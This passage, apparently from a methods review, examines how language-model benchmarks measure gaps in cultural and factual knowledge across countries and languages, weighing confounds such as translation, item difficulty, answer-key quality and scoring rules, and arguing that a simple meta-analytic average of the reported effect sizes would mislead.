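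The crossed design is better for comparing languages than for comparing countries. It tests the same facts in every language, so harder facts can't explain a lower score in Chinese, although machine translation might. Because the facts about each country appear in the same mix of languages, language can't easily explain a lower score for Germany, but the facts about Germany may be harder.

Some of the language gaps also arise because models fail to give a usable answer. Llama 2 7B located only 3.8% of the monuments correctly in Hindi, when guessing would give 25%. Llama 3 8B scored 59% on monuments in English and 89% in German, while each of the other seven models scored within half a point of its best result in English. Llama 3 8B probably gave many correct English answers in a form that the scoring program didn't accept.

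The paper also measures consistency, which is the share of facts a model knows in at least one language that it knows in all seven. GPT-4's consistency was 63% for monuments and 28% for leaders. Guessing lowers this measure. A model might know half of the facts in every language and guess independently on the rest. With one question per fact in each language, as GPT-4 had, it would guess at least one of seven answers correctly for 87% of the facts it doesn't know. Its consistency would be only about 54%, even though it knows the same facts in every language.

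### Does the language bring a culture with it?

Changing the language of a question may also change how a model interprets it. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, wrote 20 requests for advice, on topics such as sleep and job interviews, and put them to five open models in six languages. They then translated the answers into English and used another model to classify which of six cultures each one reflected. It usually chose the culture associated with the answer's original language.

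Language and culture seem hard to vary independently, since a model may treat a question in Hindi as a question from India. The evidence for this has weaknesses, because the judging model had to choose a culture and couldn't answer "none", and one supposedly neutral request gave a house price in "lacks", a spelling of the Indian unit lakh (100,000).

Jain and Chopra also translated more than 750 questions from CulturalBench, a test of cultural facts about different regions, and gave them to Qwen3-14B in the same six languages. They compared the scores using the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the values to check whether several groups differ. The test statistic, H, was 45.5, with a p-value of about one in 90 million.

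Any change to a prompt can alter a model's answers, so they repeated the test with random strings of characters added to the questions. The strings lowered accuracy by similar amounts across groups (H = 1.02, p = 0.80). The p-values imply that the first test compared six groups and the second compared four. If the groups didn't differ, H would average about 5 in the first test and 3 in the second, so the number of groups doesn't explain the contrast between the results.

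The random strings show that the language effect is larger than the effect of arbitrary changes to the text, but not that it is cultural. If Qwen3-14B simply understands Swahili badly, its Swahili scores will be low for every region, and H will still be large. A pattern across regions would be evidence of entanglement, for example if Hindi raised scores on India relative to Brazil while Portuguese did the opposite. The reported test compares languages overall and doesn't check for such a pattern.

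Other results suggest that a prompt's language is an unreliable signal of country. *CULEMO* (2025), a benchmark on how people in different countries feel about events, compared local-language prompts with and without a statement of where the person lives. Naming the country raised GPT-4's accuracy by 1% in Spanish and by 21% in Hindi. Including it in every version of a question, as Zhang and colleagues did for their culture-specific items, therefore helps isolate the effect of language.

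### Countries that share a language

When two countries share a language, the query language cannot explain a performance gap between them. Choi and colleagues propose such comparisons as a next step for XL-SafetyBench, with Spain, Mexico and Argentina as examples.

*Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (Karmim, Pino and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on multiple-choice questions about the cultures of Spain and Spanish-speaking Latin America. A language model wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles about each region's culture. All nine models scored higher on Spain, by 2.2 to 10.3 points in Spanish and by 4.6 to 16.0 points in English translation.

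The gap between Spain and Latin America is just as large in English, so weak Spanish can't explain it. Easier questions about Spain could, since the two sets came from different articles and the researchers didn't match them for difficulty. Karmim and colleagues treat the gap as evidence that models more reliably serve regions that are prominent online, but supporting that would require a test of Spanish and Latin American readers. Comparing models is safer because they answered the same questions. In Spanish, Qwen2.5-14B's gap was about 0.35 logits larger than Mistral Large's, so Qwen was weaker on Latin America relative to Spain than Mistral was.

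Kawasaki's vocabulary study holds more constant by asking about the same everyday concepts, in Spanish, for all 21 countries. In one task, models had to select every common word from a list. Their scores measure overlap with the answer key, where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Nine of the ten models scored highest on Spain, and all ten scored lowest on Chile.

The results for Chile are suspiciously uniform. Scores across all countries ranged from 0.21 for the weakest model to 0.35 for GPT-4o, but every model scored between 0.125 and 0.152 on Chile. A strong model would normally know more Chilean words than a weak one. An unusual answer key for Chile, perhaps from a linguist who applied a different standard for common words, would explain why strong models had so little advantage. Country rankings also depend on question format, since Equatorial Guinea came third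 on average when models chose from a list but last when they answered yes or no about one word at a time.

Comparing countries that share a language therefore does not rule out item difficulty or answer-key quality as explanations for a performance gap. A stronger design would combine several of the methods above. Researchers could write questions about Spain, Mexico, the United States and the United Kingdom and ask them all in both Spanish and English. They would write half of each country's questions in Spanish and half in English, then translate them, so that neither language always had the original wording.

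This would show whether Spanish helps more on questions about Spain and Mexico than on questions about the other two countries. Differences in question difficulty would cancel out, as they do in the KnowledgeGap. To compare Spain with Mexico, the researchers would still need evidence that the two question sets are equally hard, such as the scores of similar groups of residents on questions about their own country.

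## How large the published gaps are

Published gaps between the highest- and lowest-scoring countries range from under 10 points to nearly 70. They are easiest to interpret when a study tests the same kind of fact for every country.

### The same statistics for every country

*WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) tested 20 models released in 2023 on 11 World Bank statistics for about 200 countries, including population, unemployment and carbon dioxide emissions per person. Each model answered 2,225 questions, but at most 11 per country. The score for each answer is its relative error, the absolute difference between the answer and the true figure divided by the larger of the two. Scores range from 0 for a perfect answer to 1 for the worst possible answer.

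The average error was 0.316 for North America, 0.321 for Europe and Central Asia, and 0.461 for sub-Saharan Africa. It also rose as income fell, from 0.346 in high-income countries to 0.480 in low-income ones. The 15 countries with the smallest errors all had high incomes, and the 15 with the largest all had low incomes.

These averages put a lower limit on Cohen's d. When errors lie between 0 and 1 and average m, their standard deviation can't exceed √(m(1 − m)). For North America and sub-Saharan Africa, the pooled standard deviation is therefore at most 0.48, and d is at least 0.145/0.48 = 0.30.

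The error measure may explain part of the gap. If a model overstates emissions by 0.1 tonnes per person, the relative error is about 0.01 for a country that emits 8 tonnes per person, but 0.5 for one that emits 0.1 tonnes. Poor countries have low emissions, and emissions were among the statistics with the largest disparities. Access to electricity has a different problem, since a model can correctly answer "100%" for almost any rich country without knowing anything about it. But Moayeri and colleagues found disparities for most of the 11 statistics, so problems with one or two of them can't explain the whole pattern.

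One model, from Cohere, also ran with web search, which cut its average error from 0.416 to 0.231 and its gap between income groups from 0.15 to 0.02. Its main difficulty with poor countries was apparently recalling the figures, since it could use them once it found them.

### Events drawn by one procedure

In *TiEBe*, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) compared nine models' knowledge of recent events in 22 countries. They collected the articles cited on Wikipedia pages that list each country's notable events by year, from 2015 to April 2025. DeepSeek-V3 wrote questions from these articles and judged the models' answers. Its judgments matched a human's on 88.5% of 200 sampled answers, but the sample included only about nine answers per country, too few to show whether DeepSeek-V3 was equally strict across countries.

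For twelve countries, the models scored at least 20 points lower than they did for the United States, and the largest gap was 41 points. The Democratic Republic of the Congo was among the countries with the largest gaps, but its questions are also unusually recent. About 78% concern events from 2023 onwards, compared with 31% of the American questions, and the models' training data covered little of that period.

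Almeida and colleagues repeated the comparison with events from before 2023. Nine countries were still at least 20 points behind, and the largest gap was 40 points. A 40-point gap has a Cohen's h of at least 0.82, the value when the scores are 70% and 30%. The dates of the events therefore explain some of the smaller gaps but hardly any of the largest one. But this check leaves only 31 Congolese questions in each language, so that country's score is uncertain by about 17 points either way.

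Differences in how well known the events are could also affect the results. The number of English questions about Mexico jumps from 25 for 2015–2017 to 730 for 2018–2020, which probably reflects the habits of Wikipedia editors more than the number of notable events. Long lists are likely to include more obscure events. The United States has one of the longest lists, which may make its lead look smaller than it is.

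For events before 2023, the models' average accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.73 with a country's GDP and only 0.15 with its population. Translating the questions into the local language changed average accuracy by less than three points in 10 of 16 countries, so for most countries the language of the question can't account for much of a 20-point gap. The large drops were in Amharic and Tok Pisin, which is spoken in Papua New Guinea.

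### Fact-checked statements from six regions

*Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) uses 600 statements that fact-checkers had already assessed, 100 from each of six regions. Three models judged whether the statements were true. They were more accurate on statements from the Global North than on those from the Global South, and the difference grew when they could look things up in Wikipedia.

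When the models received the official fact-check for each statement, accuracy was between 97% and 100% in every region. The remaining gap was at most three points, or a d of no more than 0.25. A difference between three errors in 100 and none could easily be due to chance.

Together with Cohere's result, this suggests that supplying information can remove most of a gap, provided the source covers every region equally well. Wikipedia may not, which would explain why it helped the Global North more. The original gap may also have arisen because models were allowed to call a statement unclear. A model that does this more often for one region will have lower accuracy there, even if its definite verdicts are just as reliable.

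### Everyday life in 16 countries and regions

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest gap. It uses the same 500 questions about everyday life for each of 16 countries and regions, including one about common snacks for preschool children. About five local people answered each question, and a model's answer counted as correct if it contained any of theirs.

On questions in the local languages, 16 models averaged 79.2% for the United States and 12.2% for Ethiopia, a gap of 67 points (Cohen's h of about 1.5). The American questions were in English and the Ethiopian ones in Amharic, so the gap reflects both the models' knowledge of Ethiopia and their ability in Amharic. It also depends on how well the scoring program recognised different forms of Amharic words.

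Across 15 of the models in the paper's tables, asking about Ethiopia in English instead of Amharic raises its average from 12.7% to 40.9%, compared with an American average of 81.4%. This reduces the gap from 69 points to 40, and h from 1.5 to 0.86. Language and the scoring of Amharic therefore account for about two-fifths of the original gap. In English, Ethiopia is no longer the lowest scorer, since Northern Nigeria averages 36.2%.

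Testing in English can widen the measured gap between countries. GPT-4 scored 79.0% on questions about Spain asked in Spanish but 67.9% in English, which widens Spain's gap to the United States from 4 points to 15.

The American questions also have more accepted answers on average than the Ethiopian ones (4.4 compared with 2.6), which makes them easier to get right. But Assam, in north-eastern India, has the most accepted answers, at 4.7, and GPT-4 scored only 54% there in English, compared with 70% for South Korea, which has 2.8. Across all 16 countries and regions, the correlation between the number of accepted answers and GPT-4's English score is about 0.41, so this difference probably explains some of the gap but not most of it.

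The answer key also omitted many reasonable answers. Myung and colleagues had people review GPT-4 answers that the program had marked wrong. Counting answers that were right only in some contexts as half correct, they found that 67% of these answers about the United States deserved credit, compared with 48% for Algeria and 39% for Spain. If the reviewed answers are typical, correcting the scores would shrink Algeria's gap to the United States from 16 points to about 11 and widen Spain's from 4 to about 7.

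On a multiple-choice version in English, GPT-4 scored 93.3% for the United States and 66.5% for Ethiopia, a gap of 27 points. Correcting for guessing among four options widens the gap to 36 points, close to the 37-point gap on the English short-answer questions. The two versions don't use exactly the same questions, but the similar gaps make it unlikely that short-answer scoring alone produced the 37-point gap.

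### One hundred templates in 20 countries

In *Macaron*, Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues (2026) tested newer models. They wrote 100 question templates, and two local people in each of 20 countries filled them in and supplied three wrong options for each question. One template is about how many of four listed gifts are suitable for a wedding. Each question exists in English and in the local language.

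The paper describes its country scores as local-language results for all question types, but their averages match the multiple-choice results for English and the local language combined. The scores below for India and Ethiopia therefore appear to be combined multiple-choice results.

| Model | India | Ethiopia | Gap in points | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning mode | 97.0% | 87.5% | 9.5 | 0.37 |
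| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning mode | 95.5% | 80.5% | 15.0 | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.0% | 67.0% | 27.0 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 89.5% | 50.0% | 39.5 | 0.91 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.5% | 39.0% | 46.5 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.5% | 37.5% | 15.0 | 0.30 |
| Average of 21 models | 78.4% | 49.3% | 29.1 | 0.62 |

The gap is small for the weakest model and the strongest ones, and largest for those in between. Llama 3.2 3B scores too low on both countries to show a large difference, and it can get 25% by guessing. Gemini 3 Flash answers most questions about both correctly. An average over many models therefore depends heavily on which models the researchers chose.

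A shared template can still be harder for some countries, for example when it asks a model to count provinces and the country has many. Ambiguous questions are a less likely explanation for the 29-point gap in accuracy. Three more local people answered every question, and all three agreed on 91.3% of the Indian questions and 89.1% of the Ethiopian ones, a difference far too small to explain the gap.

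India ranked first in this study but had the lowest average of ten countries in XL-SafetyBench, which is a reason not to rank countries from one benchmark. The two studies used different models and tasks, and their Indian items may also have differed in difficulty.

### Five Chinese-speaking regions

Large gaps also appear between places that share a written language. In BLEnD, GPT-4 scored 81% on questions about South Korea and 49% on questions about North Korea, both asked in Korean. Some of that gap came from vocabulary. Reviewers found that GPT-4 often answered questions about North Korea with words that only South Koreans use. When the questions were in English, the gap was 23 points instead of 32.

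In *RegioZH*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of difference in Chinese. Local authors in five regions wrote 2,607 questions about regional slang, idioms and customs, and experts in Chinese linguistics reviewed them. The table shows the 11-model average, the two strongest models and a group of human test-takers.

| Region | Average of 11 models | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
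|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 60.9% | 77.6% | 81.9% | 83.4% |
| Mainland China | 58.1% | 81.0% | 78.8% | 85.6% |
| Malaysia | 54.2% | 71.9% | 73.6% | 78.1% |
| Hong Kong | 39.4% | 61.5% | 80.8% | 81.5% |
| Singapore | 31.5% | 57.7% | 42.7% | 79.5% |

The models' average gap between Taiwan and Singapore is 29.4 points (h = 0.60), or 1.22 logits. Harder questions may explain part of this gap, since people also scored lower on the Singaporean questions, but only by 3.9 points, or 0.26 logits. If the added difficulty is the same for models as for people, it explains about a fifth of the gap and leaves 0.96 logits unexplained.

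The scoring rule may account for some of the rest. A question can have several right options, and a model gets credit only if it picks exactly the right set. With four options, a model that judges each one correctly 88% of the time will get about 61% of questions fully right, while one that does so 75% of the time will get about 32%. A 13-point difference in judging single options can become a 29-point gap in scores. People faced the same rule, but the models may have been worse at choosing several answers at once. Zheng and colleagues report that neither the number of options nor the number of right answers fully explains the regional differences.

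The gaps also vary by model. DeepSeek-V3.1 comes within a point of the human score for Hong Kong but is 37 points below it for Singapore, while GPT-5.1 is 20 points below the human score for Hong Kong and 22 for Singapore. Because the models answered the same questions, these contrasts are good evidence of real differences in their knowledge. Telling models to act as a regional expert had little effect. In a test of five models, it raised scores by 3.8 points for Singapore and 2.8 for Taiwan, which narrowed the gap between the two by only a point.

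### Whether the gaps have narrowed

The best evidence of change in these gaps comes from testing successive versions of a model on the same questions. In Macaron, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 95.5% on India and 64.5% on Ethiopia in its standard mode. Gemini 3 Flash scored 96.5% and 81.5% in the same mode, so the gap fell from 31 points to 15.

Some narrowing was inevitable, because scores on India could rise at most 4.5 points above the older model's. But the gap also shrinks on the logit scale, from 2.5 to 1.8. The newer model still makes about five times as many errors on Ethiopia as on India, down from about eight times as many for the older model.

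In TiEBe, GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o by 14 points on all events but by only two on events from before 2023, so its advantage came mostly from knowing more about recent events.

Large gaps also remain where models have very little text to learn from, as with Ekpeye in Global PIQA. *ListQA* (2026), which asks models for complete lists of facts, found lower scores for Africa and Asia than for the Americas and Europe in every model family it tested. North America supplies 78% of its questions, so a high overall score can hide poor results for Africa.

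WorldBench and BLEnD tested models from 2024 or earlier, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. Even the models tested in Macaron and RegioZH are at least a generation behind today's leading systems. Gaps on such questions are probably smaller now, as the Gemini results suggest, but the older figures can't show by how much.

### Patterns across the studies

The table lists one large gap from each study, with an effect size calculated from the published figures. Individual answers are the unit throughout.

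| Study | Items | Models | Gap | Effect size | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moayeri and colleagues, same statistics everywhere | Up to 11 per country | 20 | 14.5 points of relative error, North America and sub-Saharan Africa | d at least 0.30 | Relative error is harsher on small values |
| Almeida and colleagues, events before 2023 | 31 Congolese and 2,222 American, in English | 9 | Up to 40 points, United States and other countries | h at least 0.82 | Some countries' events are more obscure |
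| *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, with the official fact-check supplied | 100 per region | 3 | At most 3 points between regions | d at most 0.25 | Chance |
| Myung and colleagues, same questions everywhere | 500 per country | 16 in local languages, 15 in English | 67 points in local languages and 40 in English, United States and Ethiopia | h of 1.5 and 0.86 | Number of accepted answers and scoring of Amharic |
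| Elsetohy and colleagues, shared templates | About 100 per country, in two languages | 21 | 29 points, India and Ethiopia | h of 0.62 | Difficulty of the local content |
| Zheng and colleagues, local authors | About 520 per region | 11 | 29 points, Taiwan and Singapore | h of 0.60 | Exact matching of several answers |

Models score low on African countries in WorldBench, TiEBe, BLEnD and Macaron, and on African languages in Global PIQA. The measurement flaws that could explain these scores differ between studies. For example, relative error can't affect BLEnD, and the number of accepted answers can't affect Macaron's multiple-choice questions. A real weakness in the models is more likely than a separate flaw lowering African scores in each study.

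The studies could still share a flaw, because statistics, news reports and paid question writers may all be less reliable or harder to find in poorer countries. Errors in the answer keys would then lower those countries' scores in every study. In BLEnD, the most common answer to a typical question came from 2.8 of five people in Northern Nigeria, 3.1 in Ethiopia and 3.2 in the United States. Unreliable answers might therefore help explain Northern Nigeria's low score, but they don't explain Ethiopia's well.

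Weak models also lose more accuracy than strong ones when the question is in a language with little online text. In Macaron, switching from English to the local language lowered multiple-choice accuracy by 6.8 points on average for open-weight models and by 1.3 points for the closed models in reasoning mode.

National wealth explains less than the first two studies suggest. Singapore is rich but comes last in RegioZH, and South America is among the best-scoring continents in ListQA. The amount of text about a place in the relevant language may matter more, but none of these studies measured it directly.

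### Why a simple average of the effect sizes would mislead

A meta-analysis combines results from several studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. This works well when the studies estimate the same quantity, or related quantities that differ in known ways. The gaps in the table don't meet that condition. Each one combines several effects:

observed gap = difference in knowledge + effect of language + difference in difficulty + effect of scoring + chance

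More questions reduce only the last term.

Weighting by precision can therefore make the result worse. For Ethiopia, h is 1.5 in BLEnD's Amharic results and 0.37 for Gemini 3 Flash in Macaron. With 500 questions per country to Macaron's 100, BLEnD would get five times the weight, and the combined h would be about 1.3. That number doesn't describe any actual comparison, because BLEnD compared Ethiopia with the United States, using older models and written answers in Amharic, while Macaron compared it with India, using a newer model and multiple-choice questions in two languages.

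Choosing the largest gap in each study adds another bias, because the gap between the highest and lowest scores grows with the number of countries. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 70% everywhere. With 100 independent questions for each of 20 countries, chance alone would put the best and worst countries about 17 points apart on average. With 520 questions for each of five regions, the average gap would be about five points.

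The results are also not fully independent. GPT-4o or a closely related model appears in several studies, and treating the 21 models tested on Macaron as separate results would count the effect of any unusually hard Ethiopian questions 21 times.

A more defensible analysis would fix the comparison in advance, for example the United States and Ethiopia in English. It would include the same models in every study where possible, correct multiple-choice scores for guessing, and convert all gaps to logits. It would also use human scores or anchor items to adjust for difficulty, and treat each question set as one source of evidence no matter how many models answered it. Where studies lack the data for these adjustments, it would report their gaps side by side, grouped by design and query language.
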